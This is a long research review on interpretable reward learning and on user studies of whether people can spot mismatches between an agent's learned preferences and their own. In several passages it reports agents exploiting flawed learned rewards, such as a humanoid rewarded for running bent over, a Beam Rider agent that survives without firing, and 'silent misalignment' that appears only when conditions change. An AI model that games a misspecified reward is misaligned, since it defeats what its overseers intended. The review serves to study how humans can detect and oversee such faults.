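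To grow the tree, the software starts with a single leaf and tries every feature with every threshold that occurs in the clips. It keeps the test that most reduces the total squared gap between each step's share and the reward at its leaf, then finds the next test the same way. Once the tree reaches a maximum size, the software removes tests one at a time. It then chooses the size that minimises the error on the original answers plus a penalty for each leaf, which favours trees small enough to read.

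Suppose three clips of the humanoid are each ten steps long and have estimated scores of 10, 0 and −10 (in arbitrary units). Each step's share of its clip's score is then 1 in clip 1, 0 in clip 2 and −1 in clip 3. If all 30 steps are in one leaf, that leaf's reward is 0 and the total squared gap is 20.

The robot's back is straight in 8 steps of clip 1, 5 of clip 2 and 2 of clip 3. Testing for a straight back gives leaves with rewards of 0.4 and −0.4 and reduces the gap to 15.2. The torso is above 1.2 metres in 6, 5 and 4 steps, so testing for height would reduce the gap only to about 19.5. The software therefore tests the back first. Suppose that the best second test divides the bent steps by speed, which brings the gap down to 10.4:

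| Leaf | Steps in clip 1 | Steps in clip 2 | Steps in clip 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back straight | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Back bent, moving at 1 metre per second or more | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Back bent, moving more slowly | 0 | 2 | 8 | −0.8 |

Under this tree the three clips earn 4.0, 1.6 and −5.6 in total, which matches the person's ranking. But the middle row is probably a mistake. The person may have liked clip 1 only for its eight upright steps, but the software spreads the score evenly, so the two fast, bent steps get the same credit. An agent trained on this tree could collect the highest reward by running with a bent back.

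A reader could spot the problem in one line of the reward-rule tree before anyone trained the agent. A preference tree would show at most that some bent postures ranked high, and the reader would have to guess that speed was the reason.

### Faults that researchers found by reading

Bewley and Lecue found an error of this kind, which they call causal confusion, in a tree for a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. They built the tree from the choices of 62 people. Its rewards near the goal made sense, with the highest for being within 1.16 units and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further away, though, it penalized the car for leaving a narrow corridor along its starting direction, and inside the corridor it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal.

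The corridor rule came from the choice of clips. The goal's position varied, but the car always started facing the same way and reached the goal more easily when the goal was straight ahead. Most successful clips therefore showed the car driving straight forwards. Agents trained on this tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes did not move towards it.

In another experiment, one person gave feedback while an agent learned to land a spacecraft. The first tree rewarded low altitude regardless of descent speed, and the agent crashed. Bewley and Lecue then repeated the experiment with the same number of answers spread over more of the training. The second tree penalised descending faster than 0.55 units, and the agent landed more softly.

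In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) simplified the method and applied it to flying an aircraft. Their version picks the test that most reduces the number of choices the tree predicts wrongly. They generated the choices from a hidden reward formula, so they could compare the tree with that formula. In one task, the agent had to follow another aircraft at a distance of 20 units without dropping below an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and included the altitude limit, but the shortest distance in any of its tests was 43.3, more than twice the target. It also tested features that the formula didn't use.

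Agents performed modestly worse when trained on readable rewards. On three flying tasks, agents trained on these trees typically fell short of an agent with the true reward by 4% to 12% of the score gap between that agent and one that acted at random. Agents trained on a neural network's reward fell short by less than 2%.

### Trees that take images

Both methods need someone to choose the features in advance. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoided this with differentiable trees, which can take the pixels of an image as input. Instead of testing one feature against a threshold, each branching point combines all the inputs into a probability of going left:

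probability of going left = σ(β(**w** · **x** + *b*))

Here **x** is the list of inputs, **w** gives each input a weight, *b* shifts the result, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A larger β pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. For video games, each branching point also contains a small image-processing layer. The reward for a state is the average of the leaves' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. For example, if a tree has one branching point, with an 80% chance of going left to a leaf worth 1 and a 20% chance of going right to a leaf worth 0, the reward is 0.8.

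Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the reward, so the software can adjust all the tests and leaves together with the methods used to train neural networks. But the tests no longer have names. For the games, Kalra and Brown sorted images by their probability of going left at each branching point and looked at the images at both ends. A reader of such a tree must again compare pictures to find out what distinguishes them, as with preference trees.

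Their simplest tree was for balancing a pole on a cart. The choices used to train it favoured keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. The tree mostly tested the pole's angle, and none of its tests clearly captured the limit on the cart's position. In the random clips used for training, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached that limit, so the choices contained little information about it.

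An agent trained on this tree could still get a perfect score of 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the limit, the agent averaged about 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because an agent trained on the wrong reward behaves correctly until conditions change.

Kalra and Brown found two more faults in trees for Atari video games. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded images with bricks missing, and they found no sign that it detected hits. In Beam Rider, the tree gave a reward of 1 when the player seemed about to destroy an enemy ship and 0 just after the ship was destroyed. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently gave both flashes a low reward. Agents trained on it moved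 to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. A neural network trained on the same choices led to the same behaviour, but Kalra and Brown could not diagnose its fault before training an agent.

Larger trees were harder to read. Kalra and Brown could see some trends in a tree that had up to 16 leaves and recognised the digits 0 to 9, but they could not tell exactly how it sorted them.

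Readability can also conflict with performance. The averaged reward mixes all the leaves, so no single path through the tree explains it. Using only the most probable leaf solves this problem but can make the agent perform worse. In Beam Rider, the average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, was 95 with the averaged reward, 64 with the single leaf, and 255 for the neural network's agents.

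### Who read the trees

In all of these studies, only the authors read the trees. Bewley and Lecue's 62 participants rated their own expertise and how likely they thought the method was to work, but were not asked to read a tree. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, proposed that reward trees could justify the scores given to pilots, but again tested them only with simulated choices. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, developed software that adapts decision trees to users' wishes about the trees themselves, such as how easy they are to audit, but they also simulated the users.

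Unlike an ordinary reader, Kalra and Brown knew the true reward in most cases, and for the pole they also knew that the training clips were biased. The fault in that tree was a missing rule, and a reader who hadn't thought about the edge of the track would see nothing odd. Beam Rider is better evidence, because there they noticed something unexpected and investigated it. But they are specialists reading their own tree, so it doesn't show that a non-expert could do the same.

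### Checking rules in a robot game

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested outside readers on a related kind of explanation. They used rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot must always do, or must do at some point. They also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

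The study had 62 adult participants. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the rest came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each person judged 30 rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game for blue. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

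Suppose a rule requires blue to stay away from red and reach the flag within 20 steps. The rule is invalid because a robot that reaches the flag and stays there obeys it but does not win, even though many other plans that obey it would win.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule would give about 50%.

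The researchers showed the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols cannot fully explain the errors. Participants still tended to prefer the text.

Participants approved rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, a person who imagines blue taking the flag home would approve the rule without thinking of the robot that stays put.

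Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. So a person checking an agent could not make up for this bias by acting only on the judgements they felt sure of.

### Having people work through examples

In a follow-up, *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to help people by having them construct examples. Their 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, each judged ten rules for a similar game. One group only read the rules. The other two groups had to draw routes that obeyed each rule before judging it. They needed three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that broke the rule.

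Accuracy was 62% for the group that only read, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback. The differences were not significant, although drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because this study had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The 65% also excludes eight people who met the researchers' criteria for having given up.

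Without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey, so some participants had not understood the rule. But when a rule was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. They could follow the rule and still miss the routes it allowed that would lose. One participant described a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

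Affirmation bias did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rule was valid. The procedure may have discouraged the bias in two of the groups, where people needed three routes to approve a rule but only one to reject it. That cannot explain the result for people who only read the rules, so it is uncertain how general the bias is.

### Predicting what an agent will do

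The format of an explanation did matter in an experiment with an easier task. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict what a simulated car would do next on a motorway. Only 46 reported any computer science experience. Each participant answered four questions after watching short videos, then the same kind of questions with an explanation of the car's policy. The explanation was a decision tree, a plain text version of the tree, a simplified text or a short program.

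People who saw the tree answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw either text, but participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People in the capture-the-flag study also preferred a format other than the one that helped them most, so asking people whether they find an explanation clear is a poor way to find out whether they understand it.

The tree was less clearly the best choice for non-experts. Among participants with little computer science experience, prediction scores with the simplified text improved relative to scores with the tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay relied on participants' ratings of their own experience, but the result suggests that a study of mostly programmers could overestimate how well trees work for other people.

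Differences in the readers' tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Siu and colleagues. A person can predict the car's next move by following one path through a tree with at most three tests, but to validate a rule, they have to consider every plan it allows.

Some checks on a reward tree are harder than others. A reader can look up the reward for a crouching robot by following one path, and can find a leaf that rewards the wrong thing by reading each leaf, which is manageable if there are only a few. Noticing a missing rule is harder because the reader has to think of something the tree doesn't contain. Predicting how an agent trained on the whole tree would behave requires considering which sequences of states it could reach and what each would earn.

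### Choosing between two rewards

Even specialists struggle to predict a reward's effects. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all of whom had done research in the field, to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid game about finding food and water. The participants first saw an expert's ranking of 12 clips, then picked the reward that better fitted the expert's preferences. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on that reward performed better than agents trained on the other one.

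When shown only the two rewards, the participants chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One commented that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

The same people succeeded 93% of the time and reported less mental effort when they also saw each reward's trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely the reward's ranking of the clips matches the expert's. They succeeded 95% of the time when they saw a picture of the two rankings as well.

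The sample is very small, and the score may have helped participants without improving their understanding, since they could simply pick the reward with the higher number. The study shows that a good summary can lead people to the right choice, but not that they could say what was wrong with the other reward. The picture is more relevant to preference trees. It showed the expert's ranking beside the reward's, with lines between them, so people could see which clips had changed places. One participant said it showed what behaviour the reward favoured. But nobody saw the picture without the score, so the study can't separate its effect from the score's.

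### Deduction and recognition

A supporter of preference trees could object that most of these tasks require deduction, whereas comparing two trees of pictures requires only recognition. Participants in the logic studies had to search a large set of possible plans for one that would fail, while the 20 people who compared the humanoid's trees could see both sets of postures at once.

This objection has considerable merit. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several rules and asking which is valid, rather than asking them to approve or reject a single rule. They also suggest showing examples of the behaviour each rule produces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from a similar idea: users who cannot write a rule in temporal logic may still be able to judge whether an example of behaviour is acceptable. The software asks for these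 judgements and discards every candidate rule that conflicts with them.

So the 45% accuracy in the capture-the-flag study is a poor predictor of how well people would do with preference trees. But while recognition lets people notice that two trees differ, they need more than that to say what the difference is or judge whether it matters. Kalra and Brown could see that a yellow flash led to a low reward in Beam Rider, but they had to look into the game further to find out why.

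Affirmation bias could also affect people who compare pictures. Someone who wants to know whether an agent followed their advice might see one upright posture near the top of the agent tree and stop looking. If people are asked "Does this agent want what you want?", a tendency to say yes leads them to miss mismatches. Verma and colleagues instead asked whether the trees conveyed *different* preferences, so the same tendency would have produced correct detections.

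A combined display might work better than either kind of tree alone. The software could fit a small reward tree to the humanoid's shaped reward and show a few typical postures at each leaf. People could use the pictures to recognise what each rule means, and the tree's tests to describe how the postures differ. The tree would only approximate the shaped reward, so the software should also report how often the tree and the shaped reward rank a pair of states differently.

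The tests would have to use features that a layperson understands. Most people could understand "back within 20 degrees of upright," but the aircraft tree includes terms such as closing speed and line-of-sight error, which might mean little to someone who doesn't fly. Somebody would also have to write code to calculate the angle of the humanoid's back, because it is not one of the 348 numbers in the humanoid's state.

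## Whether laypeople can judge an agent's preferences from other explanations

Since 2020, researchers have run several experiments in which people judged an agent's preferences from explanations other than a preference tree. Most of these experiments had more participants than the 20-person study. The researchers had usually built the agents and knew the right answers, so we can compare participants' accuracy with random guessing. But the questions varied a lot in difficulty, so a higher percentage of correct answers on one isn't necessarily a better result than a lower percentage on another.

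### Which reward does the agent care about more?

An agent often earns several kinds of reward at once. A simulated car might get points for changing lanes, for driving fast and for being in the right-hand lane, and its total score doesn't show which of these matters most to its choices. Reward decomposition keeps them separate. During training, the software learns one estimate for each type of reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum:

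value of an action = sum, over all types of reward, of the future reward of that type expected after the action

Suppose the car estimates that moving right will earn 4 points for lane changes, 3 for speed and 20 for the right-hand lane, while accelerating will earn 3, 6 and 15. Moving right has the higher total, 27 against 24, so the car moves right. A bar chart of the six numbers shows that it gave up some speed for the right-hand lane. The bars show estimates that the agent uses to act, unlike the agent tree, which comes from the reward used in training.

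Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested such bars in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 127 people judged simulated cars, and in the second, 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. Some participants watched short videos of an agent, while others saw still images with bars. For each pair of rewards, they said whether the agent prioritised the first, prioritised the second or was indifferent, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

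In both studies, people who saw the bars did significantly better than people who saw videos. Even with bars, many people got the hardest comparisons wrong. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, but only 44% to 55% of people who saw the bars recognised that it preferred speeding up, compared with 18% to 26% of those who saw videos. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, no group got above 31%, which is no better than guessing.

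The Pac-Man example also shows that a tall bar can mean a reward is plentiful rather than preferred. The maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent with no special weighting concentrates on them, although each is worth less than anything else it can eat. Septon and colleagues determined each Pac-Man agent's true preferences partly from the same estimates that the bars display, which gave the bars an advantage in that study. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well.

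Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. In the car study, confidence and satisfaction were above neutral in every group and did not differ between groups, even though the groups with bars were more accurate.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The software forces the agent, which drives a car, to take its second-best action, then lets it drive normally for seven more steps. Viewers can watch the two versions of the car move apart in one video. The software picks moments where the two versions end up in situations that the agent values very differently.

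In the first of two studies, 115 people from Mechanical Turk, who on average rated their knowledge of AI as low, judged three cars. Each participant saw four moments per car with one type of explanation. The second study had 49 participants, who each saw all three types. The table gives the average share of correct comparisons:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summary | 0.31 | not tested |
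| Video of the action not taken | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and video of the action not taken | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the nearly identical result in the first study.

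Amitai and colleagues don't state how often random guessing would be right. It would be right half the time if people had two options, and a third of the time if they could also answer "indifferent", as they could in the 2022 studies. Amitai and colleagues report that each explanation alone beat random guessing, which is possible only if guessing would be right less than half the time. Even with the explanations combined, people were wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

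The two explanations might complement each other. A bar labelled "right-hand lane" shows what the agent expects to gain without showing what it will do. A video shows its actions, but viewers can't tell from them which part of the result it values. The combination helped most with a car that earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. Because this car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one, a viewer can easily mistake the lane change for the goal. Viewers could similarly mistake the humanoid's bent posture for a goal when it may be only a side effect of walking.

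The choice of moments also mattered. Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with moments sampled at random from the agent's driving. When these moments were informative, all the explanations helped and none was significantly better than the others. With less informative moments, only the combination still helped people do better than guessing.

People liked the combination less than their scores with it would suggest. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last and 28 ranked the video alone first, even though accuracy was lowest with the video alone. One participant called the combination too confusing. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for all three explanations in both studies and did not differ significantly. In the first study, people who saw only ordinary summaries had the lowest accuracy but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out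 of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

The cars all weighted the same three factors, but by different amounts. Recognising an agent's goal should be easier when the possible goals are completely different. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* with 100 Prolific participants from North America or the UK, all with at least a high-school education.

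Four agents learned to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents was doing, then picked that agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

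Each participant answered four questions with each of four explanations:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training
- a text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influence the next action

The results below include how people did when they described themselves as confident or very confident. The last two columns are calculated from the published answer counts.

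| Explanation | Correct overall | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. With it, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with at most nine with any other explanation.

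The middle two explanations each worked noticeably better for one goal, but for reasons that don't suggest people understood the agent much better. About half the time, people given the expected rewards identified the agent whose goal was to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

People given the next action were right 46.5% of the time when the agent wanted to survive. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, including about a third of the cases where the agent had another goal, so much of their success came from giving that answer often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots, although they say this needs more research. A similar assumption could affect the humanoid's adviser, who would expect an agent to want something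 sensible.

The saliency maps misled people. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The maps show which parts of its input a neural network is sensitive to, but people seem to have read them as showing the agent's goal.

With the video, confidence was somewhat related to accuracy, which rose from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones. (The five "very unconfident" answers were mostly right, but five is too few to mean much.) With the next-action sentence, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. So people could not use their own confidence to decide which explanations to trust, because they felt fairly confident even with explanations that had taught them nothing about the goal.

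Videos did best here, whereas in the study by Amitai and colleagues the video of the action not taken did slightly worse than the bars. The most likely reason is that Towers and colleagues designed their goals to produce visibly different behaviour. A few seconds of play are enough to distinguish hunting ghosts from avoiding them. The cars in the study by Amitai and colleagues all changed lanes, sped up and used the right-hand lane, so viewers had to judge from a few short clips how much each car valued each of these. The humanoid's mismatch is more like the ghost example if the agent walks bent double, but more like the cars if it only leans a little more than the adviser wanted.

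### Does the plan fit the preferences I was given?

Participants in these experiments judged what an agent wants. An adviser also has to compare that with what a person wants. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested this comparison directly in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Their simulated robot had to deliver a package in a building. A more direct route could save time, but might mean bumping into more obstacles or driving through private areas.

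The robot's software weighs these concerns, picks a route, and explains the choice by describing up to three alternatives. For each concern, it looks for a route that would do noticeably better on that concern and that no other route beats on every concern. It then states what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the robot rejected it because the improvement was not worth the loss.

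In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would cause 0.4 more collisions on average. If the routes are otherwise the same, the robot must be treating a collision as at least as bad as a delay of 750 seconds. Suppose a person puts the cost of a second's delay at $1 and of a collision at $500. The shorter route would save $300 in time and cost $200 in collisions, so they should disagree with the robot. If they put the cost of a collision at $1,000, the added collisions would cost $400, which is more than the $300 saved, so they should agree.

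Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded seven whose answers showed that they had not understood the task. The other 99 each received a list of costs like the one above and judged whether each of three proposed routes was the best available by those costs. Across the study, half of the routes were the best. The software had planned the others with weights that did not match the participant's list.

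All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in one group also saw the explanations, and the other 49 did not. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not the same as probabilities. Their regression coefficients give these rates for a typical participant and question:

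| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched routes correctly rejected (hits) | 44% | 75% |
| Matching routes wrongly rejected (false alarms) | 32% | 11% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The explanations raised hits and reduced false alarms, so they helped people tell matching routes from mismatched ones rather than just making them more suspicious. The four percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not direct counts. The model assumes that the explanations improved the odds equally for both kinds of route, and Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant evidence against this assumption.

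Without explanations, people approved 68% of the matching routes and 56% of the mismatched ones, so their approval was a weak sign that a route matched. They could see the robot's own numbers but had to imagine what else it could have done. People checking rules in the capture-the-flag game had a similar difficulty, but in the route study the explanation supplied the alternative.

Even with explanations, people missed a quarter of the mismatches. If only one route in 20 were mismatched, explanations would raise the share of flagged routes that were actually mismatched from about 7% to about 26%, so most flags would still be wrong.

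Mismatched routes were harder to judge than matching ones, both with and without explanations, but people's average confidence was nearly the same for both kinds of route. On a scale from 0 to 4, it was about 2.8 without explanations and about 3.3 with them. People without explanations were fairly confident about mismatched routes even though they misjudged them more often than not.

This is the best evidence so far that non-experts can detect a value mismatch from an explanation, because the study included both matched and mismatched cases and had a comparison group. But the evidence has important limits, because the participants had passed a test of whether they could apply a list of costs, had completed over 50,000 tasks on the platform, and could use a calculator. They may have had no technical training, but they were practised at following instructions.

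The researchers also had to assign the preferences in order to know the right answers, but this removed a difficult part of the task. Someone who has been given exact trade-offs can work out whether 5 minutes is worth 0.4 collisions. A person who just wants the robot to be careful has to decide how much time that is worth, and may not have a settled answer. The humanoid's adviser likewise prefers an upright posture but has no set amount of walking speed to give up for it.

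### Did an update make the agent better or worse?

Someone who advises an agent repeatedly can ask the easier question of whether the new version is better than the old one. In the grid-game study by Solomon and colleagues, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected did worse than chance at rejecting harmful updates. People who watched them on a board picked to contrast the two policies rejected harmful updates much more often.

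For the contrasting board, the software chose the one where the two policies' scores differed most. These demonstrations seem to have improved people's judgement rather than just making them reject more updates. People who saw them rejected many more of the bad updates, and were also slightly better at accepting updates that improved the agent's average score.

Watching the contrasting board was a disadvantage for people who cared only about the board they had corrected. When an update improved play on the corrected board, 89.8% of people who watched a demonstration on it accepted the update, compared with 77.7% of those who watched the contrasting board. Someone who uses a robot in a single room might reasonably prefer a demonstration in that room.

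Better choices also led to better agents. After five rounds, agents scored an average of 9.77 when people had seen contrasting boards, 9.02 when they had seen randomly chosen boards, and 8.11 when the software had adopted every update automatically. At the end, participants could play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the group that had seen contrasting boards.

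Participants were about equally satisfied with the three kinds of demonstration. They felt that the board they had corrected was better for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but seeing that board didn't help them much in judging whether the agent had become worse overall.

The method would be harder to use with the humanoid. The software could find the most revealing board because the game has a known score, which participants were also told. If a person's wishes were available as a score, the software could compare the two policies without asking anyone. For the humanoid, the software could look for starting positions from which agents trained with and without advice move most differently, but those differences might be in arm movements that the adviser doesn't care about.

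### What has the agent got wrong?

People may need to know why an agent failed before they can correct it. The 2025 experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested whether they could identify the cause. Participants watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple game because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to choose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guessing would be right one time in 16.

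People who saw only the video and some snapshots were right 26.5% of the time. Another group also saw, for each snapshot, a software-generated image of what the agent had expected to find, and they were right 64.9% of the time. In the hardest case, where the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, the figures were 3% and 27%.

In this experiment, people's ratings did improve with their accuracy. Those who saw the generated images were more satisfied, found the task less demanding and reported more trust, even though the agents they watched had failed in all four scenarios. The images showed what the agents expected, which can differ from what they wanted. An adviser also has to distinguish expectations from preferences, since a robot may crouch because it prefers to or because it expects to fall if it doesn't.

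In a different approach, the software finds the gap and points it out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that learn from demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot's arm through a task. If someone carries a mug past a laptop three times, at distances of 39, 40 and 41 centimetres, they were probably paying attention to the distance. With distances of 15, 35 and 60 centimetres, they were probably thinking of something else, or didn't care.

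The software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator is known to have either attended to that feature or ignored it. It also uses a language model to rule out features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. It then displays a sentence like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations.

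Merker and colleagues tested the sentences with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants had moderate experience with robots, averaging 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so this isn't a study of complete beginners. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task as it had learned it so far, and after reading a sentence naming the feature it had not learned properly.

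Participants often misidentified the problem and concentrated on the wrong feature after watching the robot, but overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right one after reading the sentence. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on video alone, because these participants had just heard all four goals and knew that the robot was doing something wrong, yet they still often couldn't tell what it was.

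The benefits for the robot's learning were less clear. The learned reward improved slightly after the sentences and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. However, only after the sentences did the software give more weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the reward got worse even after the sentences, and when the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the advantage therefore came from the weighting, which assumes that each new demonstration was about the named feature. The sentences made that assumption reasonable, but they did not clearly lead people to give better demonstrations.

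Participants found all three conditions about equally demanding. Five preferred the sentences, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The sentences always named the correct feature because the researchers had chosen it, so the study doesn't show how people would react if the sentences named the wrong one.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), applied the idea to choices between two behaviours, which is also how Verma and colleagues collect advice. The software picks two movements that differ in the uncertain feature and prompts the person to focus on that feature. In a user study, the learned reward improved significantly with better-targeted questions and with the instruction to focus, and each made the other more effective.

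The same approach could improve the human tree. If a person's answers don't show whether they care about a straight back or a high torso, the software could show them a robot that has one without the other. The instruction carries a risk, though, because the software interprets each answer as if the person had ignored everything else. If the person can't ignore how fast the robot is moving, the software will treat an opinion about speed as one about posture.

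### Consequences, trade-offs and named features

The explanations that worked best in these experiments gave information that a preference tree omits. The humanoid is a good case for seeing what difference that information would make.

The videos also show what happens next, such as whether a leaning robot strides or falls. They can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, like the one that went to the coin's old location. Reward bars might mislead people about that agent, because it would probably still expect a reward for a "coin" there. People would be much less likely to misread a video of it walking past the coin.

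Trade-offs show how strong a preference is, which a tree doesn't. In the earlier example of the steady lean and the unstable gait, an explanation in the style of Sukkerd and colleagues would show that the agent rejected the steady lean because being upright half the time was worth being bent double for the rest. Someone who considers a slight lean almost perfect would immediately see that the agent's values differed from theirs.

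Reward bars name what the agent is rewarded for, so they could show whether the humanoid's training had outweighed the advice, ignored it or reversed it. For the upright and crouching robots in the four-posture example, splitting each shaped reward into points for staying up, for speed and for the advice gives:

| Weight on the advice | Upright | Crouching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 |
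| 0 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 |
| −1 | 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 | 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 |

The crouching robot wins in all three rows, so a tree that paired these two postures would show the same result each time. The bar for the advice would be positive, absent or negative, so a reader could tell the three cases apart. The software already calculates these parts of the reward, so the agent would not need retraining. However, these bars would describe only the current reward. Bars for expected future reward, like those in the experiments, require an agent that learns a separate estimate for each type of reward.

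How much a chart of named features reveals depends on the names. None of the humanoid's ordinary rewards is for posture, so without the advice bar, the chart would not show that posture was at issue. A bar labelled "your advice" would show the adviser that training had reversed the advice, but they would still need pictures or a video to see that the robot was now being rewarded for a bent back.

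In most of these experiments, participants also chose from a list of possible answers, such as speed or lane changes, or one of four goals. They did not have to think of the right feature themselves, so the results are better evidence of whether people can recognise a correct description than of whether they can supply one.

Unlike all of these explanations, the preference tree has the advantage of including the adviser's own choices. The other experiments either had no personal preferences to compare with the agent's or gave participants a score, a list of costs or a set of goals to apply. A tree shows what the adviser chose next to what the agent is rewarded for, and the adviser doesn't have to translate a wish into costs or features.

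It should be possible to keep this advantage while adding some of what the tree lacks. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward by showing two short stretches of behaviour that begin in the same state, and the average reward for each. In its illustration, a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, which suggests that the reward discourages swerving. An adviser could first choose between the two stretches and then see which one the agent's reward favours and by how much.

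Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. The network learned to predict the rewards of new behaviour better than before, though not perfectly. It is a poor substitute for a human adviser because it can fit a thousand examples and an adviser might look at ten, so the idea still needs a test with people.
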